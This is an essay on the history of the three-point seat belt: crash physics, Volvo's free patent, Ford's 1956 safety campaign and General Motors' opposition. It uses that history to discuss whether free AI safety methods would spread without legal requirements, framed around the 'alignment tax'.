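# Why free seat belt designs spread slowly until the law required them, and whether AI safety methods would do the same

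## The gap between the 1959 belt and general use

The three-point seat belt, the most common kind in cars, holds both the hips and the chest and attaches to the car at three points. The Swedish car maker Volvo dates the belt's first production use to 1959. Volvo's engineer Nils Bohlin designed it, and the company let rival manufacturers use the design for free. Even so, most drivers in most countries wore no seat belt of any kind until laws in the 1970s and 1980s required them to.

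Why did an effective seat belt that was free to copy take decades to reach most drivers? Would AI safety methods (techniques, tools and procedures meant to make an AI system less likely to cause harm) also go unused unless the law required them, even if their inventors gave them away?

### The second collision

*Occupant restraints* (2022), a road safety manual that the FIA Foundation produced with the World Health Organization and the World Bank, divides the crash of an unbelted person into three collisions. In the first, the car hits another vehicle or an object such as a tree. The car stops, but the person inside keeps moving at the car's earlier speed and, in the second collision, hits the steering wheel, the windscreen, the seat in front or another passenger. In the third, the internal organs hit the chest wall or the skeleton. *Seatbelts and road traffic collision injuries*, a 2011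 medical review by Abbas, Hefny and Abu-Zidan, attributes most injuries to the second collision, the one a belt can prevent.

The interiors of 1959 cars were dangerous to hit in a crash. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a US government evaluation of fifty years of safety equipment, describes the steering column of that period as essentially a rigid pole fixed to the front structure of the car. In a frontal crash, the crumpling front end pushed the column up and back towards the driver as the driver was thrown forward into it. The column caused more fatal or serious injuries to drivers in frontal crashes than any other part of the car.

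Much of the damage comes from the short distance in which the body stops. The average deceleration is v²/2d, where v is the speed and d is the stopping distance. If a car hits a wall at 50 km/h (about 14 metres per second) and its front crumples by half a metre, a belted driver stops with the car over roughly the same distance, at an average of about 20 times the acceleration of gravity. An unbelted driver hits the dashboard at close to 14 metres per second. If the dashboard yields by five centimetres, the average is about 200 times gravity. These distances are invented, but at the same speed, a tenth of the stopping distance always means ten times the average force. Speed matters even more because it is squared in the formula, so at 100 km/h each of those figures would be four times as high.

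A belt therefore works first by making the body stop with the car. It also applies the force to the hips and shoulders, which can bear it better than the face or abdomen, and keeps the person inside the vehicle. According to figures the FIA Foundation cites, 75% of people ejected from a vehicle in a crash die, though many drivers used to believe it was better to be thrown clear. Among people killed in passenger vehicles, 44% of the unbelted had been partly or wholly ejected, compared with 5% of the belted. Belts also protect other people in the car, since an unbelted rear passenger can fly forward into the person in front.

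Seat belts don't make a crash less likely. Their benefit is usually measured by when-used effectiveness, the fraction by which wearing a belt lowers a person's risk of death in a crash. *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), the latest yearly survey by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives 45% for a lap-and-shoulder belt in the front seat of a passenger car. The FIA Foundation's manual gives 40 to 50% for front seats and 25% for rear seats. At 45%, belts would have saved 45 of every 100 unbelted people who died in front seats. Some of the other 55 died in side impacts, where Abbas and colleagues find that belts have little effect on injuries.

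### Lap, diagonal and three-point belts

Seat belts are much older than Bohlin's design. *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, an article from the German patent office (DPMA), traces the first patent to 1903, when Gustave-Désiré Leveau received one in France for a four-point belt. By the late 1950s inventors had produced designs ranging from a simple lap strap to a six-point harness for racing cars, but none had become established in ordinary cars. The designs differed in which parts of the body they held and how hard they were to put on.

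A lap belt crosses only the hips and has two anchor points. It does a fair job of keeping a person in the car, but the head and chest can still swing forward into the windscreen or steering wheel as the body folds over the strap. Abbas and colleagues describe the resulting injuries to the lumbar spine and abdominal organs. The belt helps cause these injuries, but this doesn't justify riding without one.

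A single diagonal belt runs from the shoulder to the opposite hip. It protects the upper body better than a lap belt does, but it does not hold the pelvis, so the wearer can slide forward under the strap (called submarining) or be thrown from the car.

The three-point belt combines the two, with one strap across the lap and another across the chest. In Bohlin's design they meet low beside the hip. Each strap makes up for what the other lacks. A full harness, with a strap over each shoulder, holds the body more firmly, but it is cumbersome and hard to fasten with one hand, so it is used mostly in motor sport, according to the FIA Foundation. Ordinary drivers tend to leave a belt unfastened if it is a nuisance to fasten. The German patent office describes Bohlin's belt as both safe and easy to connect and disconnect.

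### Access, fitting and wearing

A seat belt design protects drivers only after three steps. Manufacturers must first have access to the design, which means that they may lawfully use it and know how to make it. They must then fit the belt, either as standard equipment or as an option the buyer pays for. Finally, the driver must wear it on each trip. Volvo's decision not to charge its rivals directly affected only access. Making and installing a belt still cost the same, and drivers still had to put it on.

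The last two steps combine by multiplication:

share of drivers protected = share of cars with belts × wearing rate in those cars

In a hypothetical town, 1,000 drivers each have a car. If 400 of the cars have belts and a quarter of their drivers wear them, 100 drivers, or 10%, are protected. Putting belts in every car without changing drivers' habits would raise that number to 250. If belts stayed in only 400 cars but nine in ten of their drivers wore them, it would be 360. With both changes, it would be 900.

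The example shows why a count of cars with belts can mislead, and why a law requiring people to wear belts achieves little when few cars have them. It simplifies in two ways. A rule that manufacturers must fit belts normally applies only to new cars, so going from 400 cars with belts to 1,000 takes as long as the town needs to replace its old ones. The wearing rate also probably depends on how many cars have belts. People who paid extra for a belt presumably use it more than people whose car came with one, in which case the wearing rate among fitted cars would fall as fitting spread.

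The Australian state of Victoria began requiring drivers and front passengers to wear seat belts, if their seats had them, on 22 December 1970. It was the first jurisdiction with a large number of cars to do so, according to Science Serving Society's *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (1991), a chapter from a book on traffic safety. In 1971 about 75% of driver seats in Victoria had belts, and about 75% of the drivers in those seats wore them. These shares imply overall use of about 56%, roughly consistent with the chapter's rounded figure of 50%. Close to half of all drivers were therefore still not wearing belts in the law's first year, partly because about a quarter of driver seats had none. The share of seats with belts soon approached 100%, because new cars in Victoria had to have them.

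### The dates

The United States required new cars to have seat belts long before anyone was required to wear them. Dubbin (1996), then chief counsel of NHTSA, gives 1 January 1968 as the date from which all new passenger cars had to have belts. The table includes this date. Its first row uses Volvo's date of 1959 for the first Volvo with the belt, but the German patent office gives 1958, the year Bohlin applied for his patent.

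| Date | Event or measurement | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | First production cars with three-point belts | Fitting | Volvo |
| 1 January 1968 | US rule: belts in all new passenger cars | Fitting | Dubbin |
| 22 December 1970 | Wearing law in Victoria, Australia | Wearing | Science Serving Society |
| Early 1970s to mid-1980s | US wearing rate stable at about 14% | Wearing | Science Serving Society |
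| December 1984 | First US wearing law, in New York State | Wearing | Science Serving Society |
| June 2025 | US wearing rate of 91.3% in front seats | Wearing | NHTSA |

The US equipment rule came nine years after the first Volvo with the belt, and New York's law came almost seventeen years after that. The second gap is harder to attribute to manufacturers. By the early 1980s, cars from before 1968 were at least thirteen years old and can have made up only a small part of the traffic. Most American drivers had a belt in their car, but about six in seven did not use it.

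The 91.3% comes from observing people on the road, which is more reliable than asking them. In June 2025 trained observers watched 143,212 drivers and front passengers at 1,624 randomly selected sites, and counted a person as belted if a shoulder belt appeared to lie across the front of the body. Allowing for sampling error, NHTSA puts the true rate between 89.2 and 93.0%. The 2024 figure was 91.2%, so the rate has more or less levelled off.

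The 2025 figure is probably slightly too high. Observers work only between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. and count only front seats, and in 2025 they went out immediately after a national enforcement campaign. Science Serving Society reports that belt use in the fatal crashes of 1975 to 1983 was clearly lower at night than by day. The older 14% comes from different counts, so the comparison is rough, but differences in method could not account for a gap of 77 percentage points.

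The remaining 9%, who ride without a belt, made up 39.7% of the adults killed in front seats during the day in 2024. A belt cuts the risk of death by 45%, so if belted and unbelted people had the same crashes equally often, the unbelted share of deaths would be about 15%. People who still ride without a belt must therefore be having more crashes, or worse ones, than everybody else.

The gap is wider elsewhere. Seventy-six countries reported a seat belt wearing rate for the World Health Organization's 2018 report on road safety, and the average for drivers was 73.5%. The regional averages, which the FIA Foundation reproduces with a warning about limited coverage, include 82.7% for Europe, 48.8% for Africa and 38.6% for South-East Asia. According to the manual, some of the world's vehicles still have no belts at all, more than sixty years after Volvo introduced the 1959 belt.

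### The alignment tax

In AI, the obstacle that resembles the cost of a belt is called the alignment tax. Aligning an AI system means making it behave as its developers intend. The entry *alignment tax* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the tax as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. It includes whatever a developer gives up for safety, whether money, time or capability.

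Suppose two companies have equally good models. One spends three months testing its model and training it to refuse dangerous requests, and the finished model also refuses some harmless ones. The other company releases its model at once. The first company pays for salaries and computing time, and it loses three months of sales as well as customers who find its product less useful. It may still have made the better choice, but it bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never buy anything from it.

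The size of the tax depends on the method. At best, an aligned system would cost no more and perform no worse than an unaligned one. At worst, alignment would destroy all of the system's performance, and a developer could only choose between an unaligned system and none. LessWrong's *alignment tax*, an entry on a forum for AI and rationality, calls this worst case "Max Tax". According to the entry, the truth probably lies somewhere between the two extremes. It also describes two responses that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes. Companies and governments can find the will to accept the tax, or researchers can develop methods that reduce it.

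A legal requirement is an example of the first approach, because it makes every developer it covers take on the burden of using a safety method. Giving the method away is an example of the second. Other developers then don't have to invent the method or pay for a licence, but they still need staff, computing power and time to apply it, and they still lose whatever performance it takes away.

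## What Volvo's free patent gave other manufacturers

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a set number of years. How much Volvo gave its rivals therefore depends on what Bohlin's patent covered and the terms Volvo set for using it.

### The belt in the patent

*Safety belt*, Bohlin's US patent 3,043,625, begins by describing a fault in earlier belts that combined a chest strap with a hip strap. Those belts passed much of the load on the chest strap to the seat's backrest. Even at low speed, the backrest could bend forward or the seat could break away from its fastenings, so the belt no longer kept the wearer off the windscreen or steering wheel. The load also pressed down on the spine.

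Bohlin anchored the belt to the car instead. One mounting is on the car's body at about shoulder height, behind the wearer and to one side, and two more are on the floor, one on either side of the seat. In a left-hand-drive car, the driver's strap starts behind the left shoulder, crosses the chest to a metal hoop beside the right hip, and returns across the hips to the floor on the left. The strap is one piece and slides through the hoop, so a single adjuster tightens both the chest and hip sections.

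The hoop is part of a small plate with two studs. To fasten the belt, the driver pushes the studs into two holes in the floor mounting, where a hinged lever locks them. One movement of the lever releases them. The driver can fasten and release the belt with one hand.

The low joint also helps keep the lap strap on the pelvis, because the strap can injure the soft abdomen in a crash if it slides up. In *Refinements of Restraint System Design*, a history of Swedish seat belts, Bohlin (1981) considers this medical purpose perhaps the most important of all. He put the joint below the hip and fixed it to the car's structure so that the wearer could not move it to a more comfortable but more dangerous height.

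### An earlier three-point belt

Two Americans, Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven, had already patented a belt with shoulder and lap straps. The patent's priority date is 19 February 1951, and Consumer Reports' *Anatomy of the Modern Seat Belt* dates it to that year. *Patent of the Day*, from the American law firm Suiter Swantz IP, gives 1955, and the US Patent Office granted the patent in June of that year. Besides cars, Griswold and DeHaven listed dentist chairs and operating tables among the possible uses.

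Their belt held the shoulders, torso and hips but buckled in the middle, according to the History.com article *Who Invented Seat Belts*. Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo*, a text for the fiftieth anniversary of Volvo's belt, classes their design as a Y-type belt, in which the chest and lap straps meet at a buckle and another strap connects the buckle to the floor. In Bohlin's V-type belt, the two straps run all the way down to one fixed point. Volvo Cars describes Bohlin's belt as "geometrical perfection rather than a cutting-edge innovation".

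Sweden's patent office was unsure whether Bohlin's belt was new enough to patent, because another type of three-point belt already existed, according to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*. *Life-saving invention* does not identify the other belt, which may have been Griswold and DeHaven's or the Y-type belt for which the Swedish manufacturer Klippan applied for a patent in 1957.

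The American patent had to differ from the earlier patents it lists, including Griswold and DeHaven's, and its two claims are fairly narrow. Claim 1 covers a car with the three mountings and a belt whose low joint attaches to the floor, so that the straps stay in place across the chest and hips under load. Claim 2 adds the single strap sliding through the joint. Neither claim covers every belt with three anchor points, so a rival could probably make a Y-type belt without Volvo's permission.

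Some of the knowledge behind the belt came from outside Volvo. Bengt Odelgard and Per-Olof Weman, two engineers at Sweden's state power company Vattenfall, had developed a diagonal belt to protect the company's own drivers. In *The Seat Belt*, a history of that work, Andreasson and Baeckstroem (2000) count the three-point construction as part of Vattenfall's research, which the company left for industry to continue from 1959. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* also describes Bohlin perfecting a prototype that somebody else had presented to Volvo.

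### The dates

Bohlin applied for a Swedish patent on 29 August 1958 and an American one on 17 August 1959. The US Patent Office granted the American patent on 10 July 1962.

The first car with the three-point belt almost certainly came out in 1959, not 1958 as the DPMA states. Bohlin's history suggests why the years were confused. Volvo made a diagonal belt standard in its sports models in 1958 and replaced it with the three-point belt in 1959. Vattenfall gives the same sequence, and the Swedish patent office also gives 1959. Wright (2024), in *How Did Nils Bohlin Change the Auto Industry?*, dates the first sale to 13 August 1959. Volvo at first fitted the belt only for the Nordic markets and introduced it in the United States in 1963.

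The US patent on Bohlin's belt was granted in July 1962, and at that time a US patent gave its owner no rights before the day of the grant. American manufacturers could therefore have built the belt for their home market from 1959 until the grant without owing Volvo anything, whatever Volvo's policy was. The patent's term was seventeen years, ending in July 1979.

### The evidence that the patent was free

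According to Volvo's own accounts, rivals did not have to pay. Volvo Cars says it "immediately" made the patent available to all car makers. A 2009 Volvo press release, reproduced by the Volvo Owners Club, calls it an "open patent", meaning that anyone could use the design for free. Volvo Group, the truck maker that once owned Volvo Cars, writes that the industry got the design "without payment or claims".

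*Nils Bohlin*, a biography from Lemelson-MIT, an American programme that promotes invention, dates the decision later, to around 1963. According to the biography, Volvo first put the belts in cars for its home market, and all its cars had front belts by the time it decided to make the design freely available.

These accounts date from decades after the event. Volvo Cars, Volvo Group and Lemelson-MIT cite no licence, notice to competitors or board decision from the period. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction investigated a popular quotation in which Volvo supposedly said in 1959 that the belt was worth more as a free life-saving tool than as a source of profit. The quotation comes from a 2013 article. Truth or Fiction still considers the gift well documented, but the oldest document it cites is Volvo's 2009 press release. The evidence for a free patent therefore consists of Volvo's later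 statements and retellings probably based on them.

"Open patent" is not a fixed legal term either, and it could mean several things:

- Volvo gave up the patent, which would have freed the design for good.
- Volvo granted a free licence to anyone who asked, perhaps with conditions.
- Volvo registered its willingness to license the design to all comers. Britain and Germany have such a procedure, but the licensee normally pays a reasonable fee.
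- Volvo kept the patent and did not enforce it.

The 2009 wording suggests that Volvo offered free licences, while *Car and Driver*, as quoted by Truth or Fiction, describes Volvo as not enforcing the patent. The difference would have mattered to a manufacturer about to design several years' worth of cars around the belt, because a patent owner that had only refrained from suing could later change its mind.

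*Spotlight on Safety*, an article in the British magazine Motor Sport from March 1961, reports that Volvo had replaced its diagonal belt with a combined lap and diagonal belt and that some British manufacturers had done the same. It doesn't mention a fee or permission. This is consistent with Volvo letting others use its design for free, but the British belts may have been Y-type belts that Bohlin's patent did not cover.

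Symonds (2019) contradicts Volvo's account in *Three-point safety belt a local invention*, a letter to a Connecticut newspaper. Symonds, a former employee of Griswold, claims that Volvo bought the Griswold and DeHaven patent and that American car makers refused to pay for the belt and used workarounds until the patent expired. He offers no document to support this, and his example does not fit the dates. A patent from 1955 would have expired in 1972, but the motorised shoulder belt he describes, which ran along a track on the door frame, reached American cars in the 1980s. His letter does raise the real possibility that a belt like Bohlin's also needed Griswold and DeHaven's patent, which permission to use Bohlin's did not cover.

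Volvo probably did let its rivals use the belt without payment. None of these accounts names a company that Volvo sued or one that paid it a royalty, and according to Bohlin, most other car makers had more or less adopted the belt's features by 1981. It is unclear whether the offer dates from 1959 or 1963, but the difference is small for American manufacturers. The patent that could have bound them began only in July 1962, so they might have owed a fee for about a year and a half at most. The period may have been longer in Europe, where separate patents applied.

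### What a rival still had to supply

Patent offices publish the patents they grant, so anyone could read how the belt worked. But manufacturers needed much more than the drawing to fit it in their cars.

Bohlin's belt needs a car body strong enough to hold a shoulder-height mounting in a crash. According to Motor Sport, this suited Volvo because its best-selling model had a tubular reinforcement running around the body behind the front doors. Many other cars were weaker at that point, and the strap could break away in a severe impact. The British standard of 1960 required a belt to withstand 4,000 pounds, roughly the force on a 14-stone (89 kg) man who stops from 60 miles an hour within six feet. A belt that strong is of little use if the pillar holding it gives way at half the load. Volvo had been building anchor points into its cars since 1956 or 1957, before Bohlin arrived, but a rival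 might have had to redesign the body of each model.

The hardware also needed years of further work, even at Volvo. Bohlin concedes that the first adjuster was "not too easy to adjust". Early seat belts often lay dirty on the floor when not in use, and in two-door cars rear passengers could trip over the loops. The emergency locking retractor eventually fixed these problems. It is a reel that lets the strap out when the wearer moves normally and locks it in a crash or under hard braking. Volvo made it standard in front seats in 1968, nine years after the first three-point belts. The first Swedish rules for retractors required the reel to lock when someone pulled the strap out with an acceleration of only 0.6 g (six-tenths of the acceleration of gravity). The belt often locked while people were putting it on, and after they complained, the authorities raised the figure to 2 g.

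Some of these improvements had patents of their own. Later American patents that refer to Bohlin's include a belt and lock that Rolf Svensson applied for in 1962, a belt from Bröderna Ottosson (the firm that became Klippan) from 1963, and a Ford harness from 1964. Volvo could not give those away, so a manufacturer that wanted somebody else's handier lock might still have had to pay for it or invent another.

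A manufacturer also had to know that its belt worked in its own cars. Swedish engineers ran full-scale barrier tests in the spring of 1958. Under the Swedish rules of that April, a belt had to pass a test with a dummy on a moving cart to gain official approval, but manufacturers could sell belts without approval. Elsewhere, many belts were sold with little evidence that they worked. Consumer Reports found in 1956 that many lap belts failed basic safety and durability tests. According to Motor Sport, the American researcher Andrew J. White offered 5,000 dollars to any harness maker who would drive into a brick wall at 12 miles an hour wearing his own product, and nobody accepted. Volvo later published its accident data, including Bohlin's 1967 study, but that study came eight years after the belt.

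Finally, buyers had to want belts. When Vattenfall asked its vehicle suppliers for seat belts in the 1950s, they replied that belts would frighten motorists by suggesting that cars were dangerous. Volvo's own customers at first resisted the three-point belt, partly because they had found the diagonal belt awkward. Motor Sport blames the high price of belts in Britain and the driver's conviction that "It couldn't happen to me".

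### How much of the delay a fee could explain

A modest royalty would have added little to these costs. Suppose a belt cost 20 dollars to make and install, and Volvo had charged a 5% royalty (both figures are invented). The manufacturer would have paid 21 dollars instead of 20. Saving that dollar would hardly have persuaded a company to install belts if it expected its customers to dislike them.

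Lap belts offer a rough check on how much a free patent matters. The idea was too old to patent, and American car makers had offered factory-fitted lap belts since 1949, yet they sold slowly. A 1978 report for NHTSA lists the barriers to belts in 1955, including poor design, high cost, installation problems and the lack of a sales effort. The comparison is imperfect because lap belts protect less well than three-point belts, so buyers who rejected them might have accepted the better design.

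Sweden provides a better test, since drivers there were already buying belts. The country's road authority estimated in 1962 that more than 60% of cars had some kind of belt in the front seats. But until the mid-1960s the diagonal belt was the most common type, and three-point belts were found almost only in Volvos. The FAA's *Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports* describe American tests on primates in which the diagonal belt was the most dangerous of four types in certain impacts. When other manufacturers moved to three-point belts, many chose the Y-type, which according to Bohlin was easier to install and market.

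Bohlin was not a neutral judge of his competitors, and the patent may have influenced their choice. Klippan sold diagonal and then Y-type belts before switching to Volvo's design in 1964. If Volvo freed the patent only in 1963, as Lemelson-MIT says, Klippan may have been waiting for permission. But Klippan also had its own patent application for a Y-type belt, which gave it a reason to try that belt first.

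If Volvo had charged a fee, some European carmakers might therefore have fitted Bohlin's design a few years later. Patent fees can explain very little of the American delay, and almost none of the failure to wear belts, which continued in the United States after the patent had expired.

Free access may have mattered more once governments began to regulate seat belts. The Swedish regulations of 1966 adopted much of Volvo's design and in practice ruled out the Y-type belt. If Volvo had restricted use of its patent, those regulations would have forced every other manufacturer to buy a licence from a competitor or design around the patent, and the Swedish authorities would have had good reason to hesitate.

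## Why American manufacturers did not fit belts unasked

Lap belts were free for any American manufacturer to copy. Nash fitted them in 1949 and Ford offered them in 1956, and the industry later cited both as proof that safety does not sell. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, argues that this conclusion is wrong. Ronan favours Ford and takes much of his material on General Motors from its critics, but he also gives figures that weaken his argument.

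### Nash's belts of 1949

Nash Motors, one of the smaller car makers, installed belts in 40,000 cars in 1949. A year later it reported that owners had used only 1,000 of them. George Romney, who later ran Nash's successor, American Motors, told Congress that the public had not wanted the belts and that customers had asked dealers to take them out.

Popular accounts sometimes say that customers ordered the belts. Origin Trace's *The History of Seatbelts* says Nash prepared 40,000 belts as an option and about 1,000 customers requested one, which would measure how many people wanted to buy a belt. In Ronan's version, the belts were already in the cars, so the 1,000 is the number of people who used a belt they had never asked for. Romney's testimony fits Ronan's version better, since customers would be unlikely to ask a dealer to remove a belt they had chosen.

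Nash had also given its customers little reason to use the belts. *The Influence of Ralph Nader's Book, Unsafe at Any Speed* (Gringhuis, 1969), a master's thesis on car advertising, reports that Nash promoted the belts as part of its reclining seats. One billboard showed an elderly woman asleep in such a seat, held in place by a belt. Nash removed the belts in 1950, claiming that some owners did not know they had them and others complained that the belts were hidden under the seat. Because Nash had not offered the belts as crash protection, the case is weak evidence about demand for it.

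### What manufacturers knew by 1955

In 1949 a manufacturer could fairly say that nobody had measured what a belt did in a car crash, but that changed over the next six years. A research project at Cornell University had highway patrolmen and doctors fill in detailed forms on every crash in its sample areas, and its first report came out in December 1954. It estimated that a fifth of crash victims were injured because they were thrown out of the car, and that ejection more than doubled the risk of a significant injury.

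Ford's engineers then compared 81 crashed cars that had belts with 81 that did not. They matched the two groups by make, weight, age and seating position, and by the type, direction and speed of the crash. The belted group did about 60% better, counting injuries of any degree. The sample was small and the result is weak evidence about deaths, but Ford's own engineers had no obvious reason to exaggerate the benefit.

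The American Medical Association asked manufacturers in June 1954 to consider putting belts in all cars, and the American College of Surgeons made a similar request in February 1955. That April, Chrysler announced that its dealers would install belts for customers who wanted them, and Ford decided to offer belts as well.

### Ford's 1956 campaign

Ford went much further with its 1956 models. It called its safety features "Lifeguard Design" and made three of them standard: door latches harder to burst open, a steering wheel with a recessed hub that gave way slowly under a driver's chest, and a mirror with a plastic backing to hold broken glass. Ford supplied lap belts and padding for the instrument panel and sun visors as options, at cost.

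Ronan gives a retail price of $16 for the padding and $25 for the padding and belts together. Gardiner's *1956 Ford & Meteor Brochures Facts Stats Archives*, an enthusiast's collection, lists them at $18 and $27, with a single belt at $5. In both sources the belts add $9, which is also the price given in The Henry Ford's museum catalogue entry, *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*.

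Ford could have made the belts standard too. A belt cost the manufacturer about $5, and Ford expected to sell more than 1.5 million cars. With five belts in each car, the cost would have been:

$5 × 5 belts × 1,500,000 cars = $37.5 million

Ronan calculated this sum himself rather than quoting it from Ford. He presents it as the investment Ford would have risked on a device that the public did not yet know how to value. It is a high estimate of the risk, because belts for the two front seats alone would have cost $15 million, and Ford could have added the $10 per car to the price. But then every Ford would have cost slightly more, while a buyer who disliked belts could get a Chevrolet without them.

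Ford spent heavily on persuasion. It raised its advertising budget by 30% to almost $21.8 million and set aside a third of that, about $7.3 million, for safety. That was nearly $5 for each car it expected to sell, roughly the cost of one belt. Full-page advertisements appeared on 18 September 1955, a few days before the cars did. Cornell's research director introduced the new models on national television. In live demonstrations, a crane lifted a car by its seat belt. Dealers received brochures that compared pictures of crashed Fords with pictures of crashed Chevrolets.

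Robert McNamara, the head of the Ford Division and later US Secretary of Defense, led the campaign. Older executives, some of them formerly at General Motors, told him that any mention of accidents would hurt sales. He cited the Cornell studies and warned that the government would step in if the industry did not act. He may also have needed something to advertise, because Ford had hardly changed its styling for 1956 while General Motors had restyled the Chevrolet. Curbside Classic's *Vintage Brochure 1956 Ford Seat Belts Selling Safety Ahead of Its Time* suggests that somebody at Ford may also have expected the parents of the baby boom to care more about safety.

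The campaign lasted about four months. Chevrolet pulled ahead in late December 1955, and in late January Ford's top management ordered the public relations department to play down safety. New advertisements about performance and styling appeared in March, and by late summer Ford's advertising no longer mentioned safety. Ford kept the equipment for 1957 but added nothing to it.

Ford's executives blamed falling sales, while Ralph Nader, the industry's best-known critic, blamed pressure from General Motors. In his account, which Ronan repeats, a General Motors executive telephoned Ford's head of sales in December 1955 to complain, and others appealed to former colleagues who held senior posts at Ford. This could be true, but Ronan's only sources for the claim of pressure are Nader's book and two dissertations, and Chevrolet's sales lead would explain the timing just as well.

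### Whether safety sold

Many people in the industry concluded from the episode that "Safety doesn't sell", according to The Henry Ford museum's catalogue entry *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*. Ronan's main reply is that many people bought the equipment. He relies on a Ford press release of November 1956, taken from Nader, that compares the new options with earlier ones.

| Ford option | First year | Share of buyers who ordered it |
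|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | 1951 | 25% |
| Tinted glass | 1952 | 6% |
| Power steering | 1953 | 4% |
| Safety padding | 1956 | 45% |
| Lap belts | 1956 | One in seven (about 14%) |

Belts started faster than power steering, which became a very popular option, but the comparison favors belts because power steering presumably cost many times more than $9. The press release also claimed that no option in Ford's history had caught on so fast in its first year. On these figures, that was true of the padding but not of belts, because automatic transmission did better in its first year.

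The one-in-seven figure may also be too high. Ronan later gives 11.2% for Ford's 1956 models. The two figures differ by about 45,000 buyers across the Ford Division's 1,468,730 cars, and he does not explain the gap. The press release may have counted orders that Ford could not fill. McNamara told Congress that Ford had suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making 50 a month, so dealers ran short.

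Ronan thinks that no more than 5 to 7% of buyers across the industry got belts. He puts this at about 304,215 belts, but that is exactly 5% of the 6,084,316 cars he reports for the year, so it must be a count of cars at the bottom of his range. Ford's 11.2% would account for about 164,000 of them, which means that only 3% of people who bought other cars got belts. At the top of his range, that share rises to about 6%. Ford's customers were therefore between two and four times as likely to order belts as other buyers, and the campaign is the most obvious reason.

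Origin Trace gives a much lower figure, claiming that only 2% of Ford's buyers chose belts in 1956. That would be about 29,000 cars, or 59,000 buckles at two belts per car, and at 1,000 buckles a day Ford would have used them up in two months. At 11.2%, Ford would have needed about 329,000 buckles, close to a year's supply at that rate. The 2% figure is therefore hard to reconcile with McNamara's testimony and is probably wrong. Somebody may have confused Ford's buyers with Nash's, since Nash's 1,000 out of 40,000 is 2.5%.

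Safety as such probably did not repel Ford's customers, since nearly half of them paid at least $16 for padding, though its looks may also have appealed to them. Far fewer wanted a $9 belt. Padding required nothing of drivers, but they had to fasten a belt on every trip, and many believed that belts were dangerous.

Ronan also cites surveys. About a month after the launch, almost 60% of car owners knew what the safety package was for and connected it with Ford. At the Chicago car show, 31% of the people who said they would like to buy a Ford gave safety as their main reason. Among people who bought one, the share was 14%. Gringhuis gives a reason to distrust the show's figure. John Crawford, an advertising man who watched the crowds there, heard people talk about styling and almost nothing about safety. When researchers stopped them in the lobby, they seemed to remember that safety was the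 proper answer.

Some Ford officials claimed that the campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than the company expected. They may have counted the 14% of the division's customers who named safety, about 206,000 people. If so, they assumed that all of these customers would otherwise have bought a different car, which is very unlikely.

Sales figures give little sign that the campaign lost Ford customers, although the industry believed it had. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, while the whole industry's fell by 26.6%. The Ford company's market share, including its Mercury and Lincoln brands, rose from 27.6% to 28.4%. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* also finds little evidence that the campaign drove people away and suggests that most buyers ignored it.

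Ford's results look worse beside Chevrolet's. In Ronan's figures, the Ford brand rose from 21.9% to 23.1% of the market and Chevrolet from 22.8% to 26.3%. In a 1966 summary that Gringhuis quotes, Ford's own market researchers found that the Ford brand's share was almost unchanged over the model year, while Chevrolet's rose 2.8 percentage points. They called the campaign a success because Chevrolet gained mostly from Buick, Oldsmobile and Pontiac. Gringhuis objects that Chevrolet, which had the same price and prestige as Ford, was its real rival, and that Ford fell behind it.

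He is right about the rival, but he attributes Chevrolet's gain to its new styling and V-8 engine, which could have produced it whatever Ford advertised. In 1957 Ford had new styling and no safety campaign, and it outsold Chevrolet. Because the styling and the campaign changed together, nobody can tell how much either contributed.

The sales figures show that nearly nine in ten Ford buyers turned down a $9 belt during the largest safety campaign the industry had ever run. They do not support the stronger claim that talking about safety ruined Ford's year. If Ford had continued the campaign, the share of buyers choosing belts would probably have grown, as it did for power steering, but belts would have taken years to reach most new cars. Ronan thinks they would have spread faster, and blames Ford's retreat for a ten-year delay and, by Ford's estimates, 200,000 deaths.

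### General Motors' opposition

General Motors made about half the cars sold in the United States, and in 1955 it openly opposed belts. Its engineering vice-president, Charles Chayne, and its safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, set the policy. The company thought safety meant preventing accidents, which it saw as a job for driving instructors, the police and road builders. It showed little interest in designing cars to help people survive accidents.

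Part of the reason was commercial. Like Vattenfall's suppliers in Sweden, General Motors feared that belts would remind customers that cars crash. If that fear was justified, Ford's advertisements could discourage people from buying cars of any make, so General Motors had a reason to object to the campaign whether or not it fitted belts in its own cars.

General Motors also raised a medical objection. Chayne said that belts "just define where you will fold under pressure". Lap belts can indeed cause injuries, but without a belt the driver hit the steering column. Gandelot cited an Ohio State University study in which researchers drugged dogs, strapped them into a cage and dropped it. The dogs suffered heart damage and internal bleeding. An engineer pointed out at the time that the dogs were wearing window-washers' belts across their stomachs, so the study was very weak evidence about people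 in cars. The Cornell researchers, who had years of data on aircraft crashes, found that belts hardly ever caused injuries.

When a reporter asked whether belts were any good, Gandelot said, "Nobody knows." General Motors had turned down a chance to help pay for research that might have helped answer the question. Ford had offered to fund a larger crash study at Cornell, but the project's director refused to take money from a single company, in case the results looked biased. Chrysler agreed to match Ford's grant. Chayne refused on behalf of General Motors, and the company's president and honorary chairman both upheld his decision. Ford and Chrysler gave $600,000 between 1955 and 1957, half of the project's budget.

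In 1955 the Automobile Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade body, set up a committee, chaired by Gandelot, to decide on a common position. Ford was not a member but took part by invitation. The committee concluded that belts were "not essential for safe driving". It said that until somebody proved belts did more good than harm in major collisions, it would be unethical for the engineers to recommend them and legally unjustifiable for manufacturers to install them or even offer them as options.

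Engineers from six companies, including Ford and Chrysler, signed this report, but Ford and Chrysler then refused to accept the findings, and the association never published it. Its contents are known from an October 1955 magazine article that Ronan cites. If the association had adopted the report, a company that sold belts would have gone against the formal advice of its own industry's engineers, and any customer who blamed a belt for an injury could have quoted that advice in court.

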